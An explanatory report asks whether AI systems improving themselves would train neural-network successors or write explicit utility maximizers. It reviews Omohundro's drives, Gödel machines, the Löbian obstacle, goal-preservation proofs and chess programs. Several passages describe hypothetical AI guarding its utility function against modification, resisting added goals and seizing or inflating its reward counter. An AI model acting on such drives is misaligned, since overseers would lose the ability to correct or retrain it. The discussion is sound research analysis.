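# Whether AI-Designed Successors Would Be Trained Networks or Hand-Coded Maximizers

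## What it would mean for an AI to train its successor or to write it

A successor is a new AI system that another AI designs or builds to replace or outdo itself. In recursive self-improvement, each AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one in turn. This requires an AI that can do AI research, and AI systems already do some of this work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. The essay describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that no one has reached that point yet.

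An AI designing its successor could train another neural network, as human developers do now. Or it could write a program that contains a goal written out in code and a procedure for maximizing it.

The choice between training a successor and writing it may affect whether self-improvement leads to a rational maximizer, a machine that pursues one fixed goal. Much of the worry about advanced AI starts from such a machine. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number so that outcomes can be ranked and gambles compared. It is easy to see how an AI that writes its successor line by line could produce a maximizer, but harder to see how a training run would, because training can pass on the maker's habits, including the muddled ones.

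### Trained networks and explicit maximizers

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, which engineers call weights. A large language model has billions of them, and its output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. Nobody picks the weights by hand. Developers start from random values, run the network on an example, measure the error with a formula (the loss, L), and use calculus to find which way each weight should move to shrink the error a little. Each weight w then changes by the rule

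w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. After a very large number of such steps the network predicts text well. Later stages of training often swap the error for a reward: the network attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both procedures count as gradient-based training. In neither does anyone install a goal. Developers get a set of weights whose behaviour did well on the training examples, and they have to find out afterwards what else it does.

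An explicit maximizer is a program that stores its utility function separately from its beliefs and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The beliefs are probabilities, P(o|a), for each outcome o given each action a. The utility function U(o) gives each outcome its number. For every available action the program computes

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o|a) × U(o)

and it takes whichever action comes out highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives this as the basic slogan of expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty.

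The arithmetic is easy to follow in a textbook puzzle that *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses as its running example. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. It can open a door or listen, and listening points to the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose the treasure is worth 10, the tiger −100 and listening −1, and the agent's program looks only one step ahead. At first the agent thinks either door is equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening one is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, and it listens. If it hears the tiger on the left, opening the right door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than listening, so it listens again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, its confidence rises to about 97%, opening the right door is worth about 6.7, and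 it opens that door.

If the tiger's value is changed from −100 to −20, the same program opens a door after a single growl, because the expected reward is now 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5. This takes no retraining and leaves the program's beliefs as they were. A trained network that plays the game well has no such number to edit, because its caution about tigers is mixed up in its weights with everything else it learned.

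### A reward function is not yet a goal

An explicit reward function does not close this gap. Its code, whether written by a person or an AI, defines exactly what counts as success, but it scores behaviour during training, and the trained network need not pursue what the code scores.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) writes learning as h = A(B, E), where E is experience and h is the learned policy that acts. B covers the choices that govern learning, including the training objective, the rules for selecting data and the optimization procedure. After training, h is deployed without the objective.

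What h learns depends on what can be distinguished in the training situations. One of the test worlds that Curtis and colleagues use is a five-by-five grid in which the agent always starts at the top left and a green goal square is always at the bottom right. Suppose a developer trains a network there with code that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the green square. A network that heads for green and one that heads for the bottom right corner, whatever its colour, would both get the full reward. In another of the test worlds, the green square is in a random corner. There, the corner-seeking network would still go to the bottom right and stop. An explicit maximizer that used the same reward code as its utility function would go to the green square, provided that its map was right.

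This is an argument that the learned goal can differ from the written one, but it doesn't show how often that happens in large models. More varied training would fix this confusion but not any that the variety failed to expose.

### The routes to a successor

An AI that trains its successor builds it through further gradient-based training of a network. SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025, is a small working example. As The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes it, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. The resulting model is the original network with changed weights.

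On the written-goal route, the AI builds an explicit maximizer whose goal is written in code. POMDP Coder, built by Curtis and colleagues, comes close. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of choice when part of the situation is hidden. A language model receives ten human demonstrations of a task and writes four short programs, which cover how the world starts out, how actions change it, what the agent will observe and what earns reward. The system checks each program against the demonstrations and sends failures back to the language model for repair. An ordinary search procedure then picks each action by using the programs to look ahead. In simulated tasks, POMDP Coder matched or beat every other method the team tried. One of those methods asked the language model directly for each move, which often left the agent stuck in a loop.

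It is an imperfect example, though. Humans designed the vocabulary of states and actions in which the language model wrote. The reward program reconstructs a reward that the task already had, so the AI is transcribing a goal rather than choosing one. The search procedure doesn't simply maximize expected reward, because its cost formula also penalizes unlikely observations and remaining uncertainty, and Curtis and colleagues state that the planner is not optimal. The system's behaviour therefore depends on the planner even when the goal is written out in full.

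The mixed route combines written and trained parts, for instance when AI-written reward code is used to train a network. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both this and the written-goal route in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They had a language model turn a game's rules and some sample play into a Python program with functions for legal moves, changes of state and reward. They usually gave the program to Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that tries out many possible continuations before it moves, and the resulting system matched or outperformed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games. They also used the same program to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method.

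The reward code can be identical in the two cases, but the tree search uses it at every move, while the PPO player uses it only in training and afterwards acts on whatever it learned. Whether the system still uses the written goal when it acts is a better way to tell the routes apart than whether it includes written parts, since nearly every AI system contains some ordinary code.

One recent experiment fits none of the routes, because it changed a model without training it or writing it a goal. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a Python workspace that blocked gradients. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test a change. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen, while smaller models of the same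 family made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication and noted that the gains do not accumulate, because each session started again from the original weights. For the purposes of this report, the experiment is closer to training, since the result is still a trained network with a few altered weights, and whatever aims it has are still in its weights.

### Incoherent preferences and inconsistent runs

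People call AI systems "incoherent" for two different reasons. One is that a system has incoherent preferences, meaning that no single utility function fits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes decision theory as concerned with how an agent's preference attitudes cohere together. The other reason is run-to-run inconsistency, meaning that the system gives different answers or takes different actions when the same task is repeated.

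A sensible rule can produce incoherent preferences. Suppose an AI system compares summaries of a report two at a time and picks the one that is better on at least two of three criteria. The table ranks three summaries on each criterion, with 1 as the best.

| | Brevity | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Summary Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Summary Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

X beats Y on brevity and accuracy. Y beats Z on brevity and style. Z beats X on accuracy and style. So the system consistently prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

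Let this system write an explicit maximizer to take over the job. The utility function must give each summary one number, and the three preferences demand U(X) > U(Y), U(Y) > U(Z) and U(Z) > U(X). Chain them together and X has to score higher than itself. One preference must go. Of the six possible orderings of three summaries, three keep two of the preferences and the other three keep only one, so the system has to decide which of its own judgements to drop, and the decision will be there in the code for anyone to read. (It could escape by giving numbers to finer outcomes, such as "Z, when X was the alternative". But a utility function with that much freedom fits any choices whatever and rules nothing out.)

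Dropping one of the three preferences is arguably an improvement. An agent that kept all three, and would pay a small fee for each swap to something it liked better, could go from Z to Y to X and back to Z, poorer by three fees. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of rationality rule out such cycles. *Expected utility*, by Fabiano, RobertM and colleagues, recounts how they proved the expected utility theorem, which shows that anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility.

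The same system could train a network to copy its choices. Each training example is a pair of summaries labeled with the system's pick, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to that pick. The loss approaches zero as p approaches 1, whether the pair is X and Y, Y and Z, or Z and X. The network takes both summaries as input together, so its output on one pair doesn't constrain its output on another, and it can reproduce the whole cycle.

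A trained successor can inherit the cycle in its maker's choices, but it doesn't have to. If the maker first fits a reward function that scores each summary on its own, the scores can't contain the cycle, for the same reason that U can't. Training on those scores pushes the successor towards a consistent ranking. So even among trained successors, consistency depends a good deal on whether the successor learns from the maker's choices or from a single scale that the maker built out of them.

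Run-to-run inconsistency is different from cyclic preferences. If a system picks X over Y in only 70 of 100 runs, the variation could be noise around a utility function. An explicit maximizer can also vary this way if its planner samples possible futures at random, even though U stays the same. A network that always gives its most probable answer can be consistent across runs and still have cyclic preferences. Comparing majority choices over many runs can separate the two. If the choices come from one utility function, and the option with higher utility wins more than half the time, the majority preferences among three options can't form a cycle.

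Training to copy can also pass on this kind of randomness, because the loss on that pair is smallest when the network picks X 70% of the time. But randomness weakens the classic argument less than circular preferences do, because a noisy maximizer still moves towards its goal on average, while a system with circular preferences has no single goal.

### The claims at issue

The case against expecting AI to turn itself into a coherent maximizer rests on the claims that its successors will most likely be trained and that trained successors will inherit their maker's incoherence.

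Current forecasts tend to assume, without arguing for it, that an AI would train its successor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's own essay likewise describes a future in which agents "build and train models themselves". That is a reasonable guess from present practice, but an AI much better at programming than today's might choose differently, and the game-playing programs above show that written code sometimes works better.

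*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) notes that models already generate training data, evaluate checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a network) and steer training runs for their successors, and that a successor "may inherit" its maker's objective and preferences. The summaries show that a cycle can survive copying. Experiments would have to establish whether real training preserves such traits or removes them, and the answer may differ from one trait to another. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors.

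The claims can fail separately. If AI systems come to write their successors as explicit maximizers, those successors will be the kind of machine the classic argument assumes. If they keep training networks but each round of training removes some of the preference cycles, later generations could gradually become coherent without anyone writing down a utility function. The classic conclusion would then still apply, though it would take longer to do so.

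## 1965–2016: self-improvement as rewriting source code

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

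Good expected the first such machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how brain cells work together. He didn't try to guess how later machines would work, because machines would design them. Later writers often pictured something more specific, a program that reads its own source code, finds an improvement and edits itself. It is easy to imagine such a program having a goal, because source code has an obvious place to put one.

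Good's reasoning doesn't imply that the machines at the end of the chain would be rational maximizers. Each could be more intelligent than its maker and still have goals that were just as inconsistent. Four decades later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument that self-improvement would make a machine's goals consistent.

### Omohundro's argument

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on a single architecture, which he took from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He based this claim on the waste of resources. Everything a system does uses up space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do work). In a September 2007 lecture, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, he used "vulnerability" to mean anything that uses up these resources with no benefit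 by the system's own standards.

His simplest example is a circular preference like the one about the summaries. A person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley can drive around all day and end up back in Palo Alto with less time and fuel.

Inconsistent probabilities can be just as expensive. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 60% chance of landing tails. It will pay $6 for a ticket that pays $10 on heads, and $6 for one that pays $10 on tails. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent pays $12, collects $10 and loses $2 however the coin lands. Omohundro calls such offers "Dutch bets". By the expected utility theorem, a system with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximizer.

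The theorem was decades old by then, but the earlier proofs started from axioms of rationality, and Omohundro saw that an AI with a complicated history might have no reason to obey them. He thought it was a much stronger argument that breaking the axioms would leave the AI worse off.

Omohundro then had to explain why an AI would fix weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. He told a story about a male bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew into the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would remove this habit if shiny bumpers were common where the birds lived, but it does nothing about situations that have not come up. Competitors in a market likewise punish only the mistakes they have found. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI could examine its own design for vulnerabilities and remove them before they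 did it any harm. In a second lecture, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) qualified this, saying that the AI has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

Omohundro extended this argument from behaviour to a written goal by considering many rounds of self-improvement. Designers may at first bury a goal in a complicated algorithm. But if the system can predict the effects of its own actions, it will realize that its future versions will modify themselves too. The benefit of an efficiency gain lasts forever, but so does the damage from a subtle change to the goal, as judged by the system's current goal. The system therefore has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is and make it clear to whatever modifies it next.

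A system needs more than a verbal statement of its goals, because goals conflict. A robot meant to play both chess and checkers must decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. A utility function settles all such trade-offs. Omohundro therefore expected the system to store its utility function explicitly and to guard it, for instance by keeping copies in safe places. His chess robot would resist having checkers added to its goals, since playing checkers leaves less time for chess.

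He allowed for exceptions, most of them odd. A system might have a utility function that rewards changing that very function. It might save storage by deleting parts of a large utility function that it expects never to need. Or it might add a taste for revenge so that others would believe its threats, an idea he credited to Carl Shulman. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from the website of Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, adds cases of bargaining under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might accept some changes to its goals to avoid total destruction.

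### Where neural networks fit in

This argument was meant to cover neural networks too, so their use in modern AI is not a reason to reject it. In both lectures Omohundro named them among the possible starting points, alongside theorem provers and evolutionary or genetic algorithms, and said that all of them face the same pressures. He thought a network would be an early stage, and that self-improvement would turn it into an explicit maximizer that represents its beliefs and utility function separately.

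His two conclusions have different support. The expected utility theorem concerns how an agent behaves, and an agent could behave that way without storing anything like a utility function. The claim that the agent will write its utility function down depends entirely on the argument about future self-changes. So someone can accept that AI systems will become more coherent and still doubt that any of them will ever write a goal in code.

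Some people who took up the argument narrowed its subject further. In a note, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* defines an advanced AI's "goal system" as a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs. The definition excludes the reinforcement learning agents of the time, partly because an agent that only seeks reward might seize control of its own reward signal. The discussion therefore starts from a written goal and leaves out the question of whether a learning system would ever adopt one.

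### What a trained network would need

A program that people wrote around a clear goal meets Omohundro's conditions almost automatically. A trained network might not. For his argument to take a network all the way to an explicit maximizer, each of these has to be true:

- The network has a goal to clarify. Training might have left it with a great many habits, each suited to some kind of situation, and no aim that stays the same across all of them.
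- It cares what its successors will pursue. A system can be very good at answering questions without having any stake in how later systems answer them.
- It can find out what its goal is. A program can open its own source code, but a network would have to interpret billions of weights, and its own description of its aims could be wrong.
- A formula can hold the goal without losing much of it. It's hard to turn "write helpful summaries" into a number for every possible outcome, and a maximizer gives no weight to anything that the formula leaves out.
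- The written system performs at least as well as the network it replaces.
- Inconsistency costs more than it would cost to remove.

An AI that can do research probably meets some of these conditions, since it must plan long projects and predict the effects of changes. The conditions about reading the goal and writing it down look harder to meet, but they may get easier as AI improves, so today's networks failing them isn't strong evidence that much more capable ones will fail them too.

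The forum thread *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* opens with Omohundro's passage on implicit objectives and the objection that a program that "just happens" to make decisions people can interpret as serving a goal has no particular reason to stabilize that goal. Such a program may go on acting semi-haphazardly even with a great deal of computing power. Another contributor pointed out that bees store honey for the winter without knowing that winter is coming. A third made the same point about chess programs, which play better than any human but do none of the things Omohundro predicted for his chess robot.

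Omohundro's defenders in the thread answered that existing chess programs are too narrow to count, because they can't represent anything beyond the board. That seems right, since a chess program can't reason about electricity or off switches as a more general AI could. But the argument then depends on both general intelligence and a real goal, and general intelligence alone doesn't supply the goal.

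One exchange in the thread matters a lot for the choice between training a successor and writing one. A defender argued that any agent steers the future towards its goals and that its own future design is an easily controlled part of that future, so it has to work out its goals to specify them for the next version. A critic replied that you can construct a composite number without specifying its factors. (Someone can lay out 91 stones without knowing that 91 is 7 × 13.) The defender agreed that nobody needs to specify the goals explicitly, as long as the new agent's goals are close enough to the old one's.

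The easiest way for a network to make a successor with the same goals is to copy its own weights, which requires no understanding of those goals. Light further training might preserve most of them too. Omohundro expected modifications to wreck goals that are only implicit in a complex program. If he is right about trained networks, they have a reason to prefer a written goal, but that reason mostly disappears if implicit goals usually survive retraining. Experiments can investigate whether they do.

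### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

The most technical objection came from the AI researcher Rohin Shah in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any system at all, and call its way of choosing actions π. Now define a utility function over complete histories of the world, where h is one such history:

U(h) = 1 if every action the system takes in h is the one π would choose, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

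The system always follows π, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. It is therefore an expected utility maximizer. This holds equally for a robot that only twitches and for a ruthless chess player.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had made the same point about Omohundro's paper in *AI prediction case study 5*, arguing that even the person driving around San Francisco Bay can be a perfect maximizer if they like the drive.

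The theorem constrains behaviour only after someone decides what counts as an outcome. If the only things that matter are which city you end up in and how much fuel is left, driving in circles is a waste. Omohundro supplied that extra assumption when he talked about resources and about systems with goals like winning chess games. So Shah's construction shows that you can't deduce from the theorem alone that an arbitrary AI will pursue money, power or anything else, but it doesn't show that Omohundro was wrong about the AIs he had in mind. Shah also thought that AI might become goal-directed for other reasons, such as people wanting to build it that way.

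Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that a system with conflicting preferences is losing out by its own standards, so it has a reason to change if it can notice the conflict and modify itself. Her argument leaves open how strong this force toward goal-directed behavior is.

### Whether the pressure is strong enough

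In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace argued that nobody knows how strongly economic and coherence pressures push AI systems towards pursuing goals, or how far they would have to push a system before it became dangerous.

Armstrong and his co-authors give several reasons to think the push might be weak. One is the amount of calculation required. Suppose an agent plans N steps ahead, with S possible observations and A possible actions at each step. Working out the best action directly takes roughly N × S^N × A^N operations. With ten observations, ten actions and ten steps, that is 10²¹ operations. With twenty steps, it is 2 × 10⁴¹. Every real agent has to approximate, as Omohundro acknowledged, so it gets only part of the benefit of being rational.

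The computation that maximizing requires also affects what a rational designer would build. In the five-by-five grid where the green square is always at the bottom right, the rule "go down until you hit the wall, then go right" is optimal, and it contains no utility function or probabilities. A designer that was itself a perfect maximizer, but could give its successor little computing power, would do best to build that rule. In a more complicated world, the best successor with limited computing power might well be a trained network.

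Another reason is the risk to the AI's own values. Armstrong and colleagues describe expected utility maximizers as "totalitarian", because they will sacrifice everything outside the utility function for the smallest gain within it. An AI that doesn't fully understand itself could reasonably worry that a written utility function would leave out something it cares about, and that later rounds of self-improvement would make the loss permanent. (The law professor Peter Salib has since argued that similar worries could make AI refuse to improve itself at all.)

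Suppose inconsistent preferences waste 2 hours of an AI's computing time a year, and the AI expects to run for 10 years. Rewriting itself as a maximizer would save 20 hours. If the rewrite has a 5% chance of losing something the AI values as much as 1,000 hours, the expected loss is 50 hours, and the AI should leave itself alone. If competitors instead exploited the inconsistency to take 200 hours a year from the AI, the rewrite would save 2,000 hours and be worth the risk. Omohundro's argument is strongest when the AI is in a competitive environment and understands itself well.

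Humans seem to be in the first situation. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same trick. Armstrong and colleagues note that a perfect maximizer would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't one yet has no reason to agree. They also suggest that groups of agents might agree to give up some individual rationality for cohesion.

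In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument that advanced AI will act as if maximizing expected utility, because it will avoid exploitation and an agent can avoid exploitation only by acting this way. He concluded that the argument fails, but he thinks that working out why it fails helps show how to model advanced AI.

The AI that picks summaries can protect itself, without adopting a utility function over summaries, if it never swaps to a summary it likes less than one it has already held. If it starts with Z, it pays a fee to swap Z for Y, which it prefers. It would normally pay again to swap Y for X, but it refuses because it likes X less than Z. It has paid one fee and ended up with something it prefers to what it started with. If it starts with X, it stops at Z, and if it starts with Y, it stops at X. Nobody can drain its money, even though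 its preferences are still circular.

This agent is still peculiar, because what it ends up with depends on where it started. But this doesn't lead to anything the agent would count as a loss, so Omohundro's argument gives it no reason to change.

A weaker version of the argument survives. Armstrong and colleagues think Omohundro made a strong case that an AI *could* go from a simple goal to self-improvement and an explicit utility function, with each step helping it achieve the goal. They think the claim that AIs would very likely do this needs further assumptions. A capable AI with fairly stable aims also seems likely to fix inconsistencies that seriously hindered those aims. But a network could do this with more training, for instance on scores from a single scale, so a reason to become more coherent isn't enough to show that an AI would stop training networks.

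### The Gödel machine

An AI with a written goal would still need a way to tell which changes to itself serve that goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, proposed one in *Gödel Machines* (2003), before Omohundro's papers. He described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

The machine runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher. It also contains a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its utility function. The utility u is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

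u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each moment, T is the end of the machine's life and E means the expected value. The proof searcher works through possible proofs, looking for a theorem of the following form:

u(carry out this rewrite now) > u(leave things alone and keep searching)

When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or anything else.

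For example, suppose a machine solves 10 puzzles an hour for a reward of 1 each, and a rewrite that takes 20 hours to install would double its speed. With H hours left, the machine would earn 20 × (H − 20) with the rewrite and 10 × H without it, so the rewrite is better whenever H is greater than 40. With 1,000 hours left, the machine would earn 19,600 with the rewrite instead of 10,000, but with 30 hours left it would earn 200 instead of 300.

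A machine that keeps searching might find a better rewrite an hour later. The value of continuing to search includes that possibility, so any rewrite that passes the test also beats waiting. This is why Schmidhuber could call such rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

The requirement of proof is also the design's main weakness. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. A Gödel machine will therefore ignore some rewrites that would help. The bigger problem in practice is probably that researchers learn whether a new training method works by trying it, and they usually have nothing resembling a proof beforehand. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 therefore drops the proof requirement and tests its rewrites on coding tasks instead.

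The problem solver in Schmidhuber's design could be a neural network, but the utility function has to be in the axioms before the machine starts. The machine can later replace that function, but only by proving that the replacement is an improvement according to the old one, so it needs a utility function to begin with.

### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

Relying on proof causes a further difficulty when an AI tries to build a successor that is also guided by proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted an agent that would approve of successors built on the same principles, and whose successors would do likewise, like identical tiles covering a floor.

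Take an agent with a goal G and a mathematical theory T. It takes an action b only if T proves that b leads to G. The agent is thinking about building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out every action that the successor will take, because if it could, it wouldn't need a successor. So it has to reason in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action leads to G.
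2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor's actions will lead to G.

The agent needs T itself to prove the second line, and T can't do that. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that if a theory proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then the theory also proves φ. Suppose T proved this for every φ, including "0 = 1". Then by Löb's theorem T would prove that 0 = 1, which would make it useless, because everything follows from a contradiction. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true, and the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

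An agent that reasons with a formal theory can approve a successor that reasons with a weaker one. Suppose T₁ is a theory T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on up to T₅. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃. After five generations, the successor uses T₀ and can't approve another agent that uses T₀. Each generation has weaker mathematics than the one before, which is the opposite of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They offered several workarounds but considered them partial.

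An AI that trains its successor doesn't face this obstacle, because it doesn't try to prove anything about the successor. Like human developers, it can test the new network and use it if the results look good, but it gets none of the assurance that the proofs were supposed to provide. In the tiling problem, G is also a precise statement that a theorem prover can work with. An AI whose goals are spread across its weights would have no such statement to use as G.

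### Which agents would keep their goals

Omohundro thought that a rational agent would protect its utility function because switching to a different one would make it worse at maximizing the one it has. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter tested this reasoning mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent values the future.

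Consider a chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins this month. If it keeps playing it will win 30. It could also replace its utility function with one that assigns 100 to every possible month, after which it would have no reason to play and would win nothing. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that value the future in these ways:

| Agent | How it judges a change to its goal | Keep the goal | Replace it | Result |
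|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 30 | 100 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 30 | 30 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, taking the change in behaviour into account | 30 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent swaps its goal for one that is easier to satisfy. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it could change its goal by accident or for some trivial advantage. Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function.

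"Harmless" here means that the agent's original goal survives, even if that goal is a bad one. Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot whose utility function is to maximize the number in its win counter. It would increase the number without playing. A realistic agent with this utility function would keep it intact and still never play chess.

The proofs also assume an agent that plans optimally. A real agent could value the future in the realistic way and still damage its goal through a mistake. It isn't obvious that a trained network values the future in any of these three ways. Its designers choose the reward function and the training procedure, but how the network responds to changes in its own goals results from training. It might resist a change in one conversation and accept it in another.

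The agents in these proofs, like the Gödel machine and the tiling agents, start with a utility function that somebody has already written. An AI with circular preferences among summaries has no such function. Several rankings fit its past choices equally well, and it would have to pick one before it could prove that a rewrite served its goal or that a successor shared that goal. A realistic agent would then protect whichever ranking it started with, even one picked at random.

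## 1997–2022: learned systems overtake written ones

The proofs about self-modifying agents assume a utility function, a model of the world and an ability to plan. Between 1997 and 2022, engineers mostly stopped writing these by hand and started training them. Chess helps show why, because both methods have produced programs of world-champion strength.

### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue was close to an explicit maximizer. Its code contained the rules of chess, so it could work out the exact result of each move, and it searched for the move that would leave it best off after Kasparov's strongest replies.

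A chess program can't search to the end of the game from an ordinary position, so it has to stop and estimate who is winning. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that a three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about 12 moves on average, counting each player's moves separately. Deep Blue then scored a position by adding up the values of the features it found there. It could recognize about 8,000 features, most of which the team had made and tuned by hand.

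One table of values covers rooks on files (the columns of the board). Its values depend on whether an enemy pawn stands on the file, what guards that pawn or the far end of the file, whether a friendly pawn is there too, how many rooks are clear of their own pawns, and how central the file is, for a total of 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations. As an exception, if a blocking pawn might capture an enemy pawn, the rook gets about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this exception was critical in the second game of the match.

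The Deep Blue team aimed to put every evaluation term from chess books on the chip, according to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. This approach depends on somebody noticing what is missing. After Kasparov beat the 1996 version 4–2, the team added features for weaknesses it saw in those games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. It also changed feature weights between the games of the 1997 match (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). Experts misjudged some weights, too. An automatic tuning tool found that the hand-set weights for pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low.

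### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in December 2017, kept the rules and the search but replaced the features with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and a number v that estimates the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

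The network starts with random weights and plays against itself. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search runs 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has tried less often. When the game ends, ordinary code scores it by the rules of chess. Gradient-based training then reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, πₐ is the share of the search that went to move a, θ stands for the weights, and c is a constant. The last term discourages large weights.

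If the network gives a move a probability of 0.2 but 600 of the 800 simulations try it, π for that move is 0.75, and the update raises the network's probability for it. If the network also estimated v = 0.4 and went on to win, the squared error is 0.36 and the update raises v. The network learns to approximate the search's results more quickly than the search can produce them, and the next search starts from better estimates.

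AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips for running neural networks, to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. (VentureBeat reports 16 of the newer chips for the version that DeepMind published in 2018.) The self-play alone took 45,000 chip-hours. After four hours, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, which still relied on handcrafted features.

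The Deep Blue figures below come from Campbell and colleagues, and those for the 2018 match between the other two programs come from *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018).

| | Deep Blue | Stockfish | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | About 8,000 features, mostly hand-made | Handcrafted features | Neural network trained by self-play |
| Positions searched per second | 126 million | About 60 million | About 60,000 |
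| Hardware in the match | 480 chess chips in a 30-node computer | 44 processor cores | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Result | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 | 6 wins, 839 draws, 155 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |

ChessBase's *The future is here* reported that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in an earlier 100-game match, played at a minute per move. The 2018 match gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero still won comfortably. The hardware isn't directly comparable, but a program that wins while examining a thousandth as many positions must be much better at judging which positions matter and how good they are.

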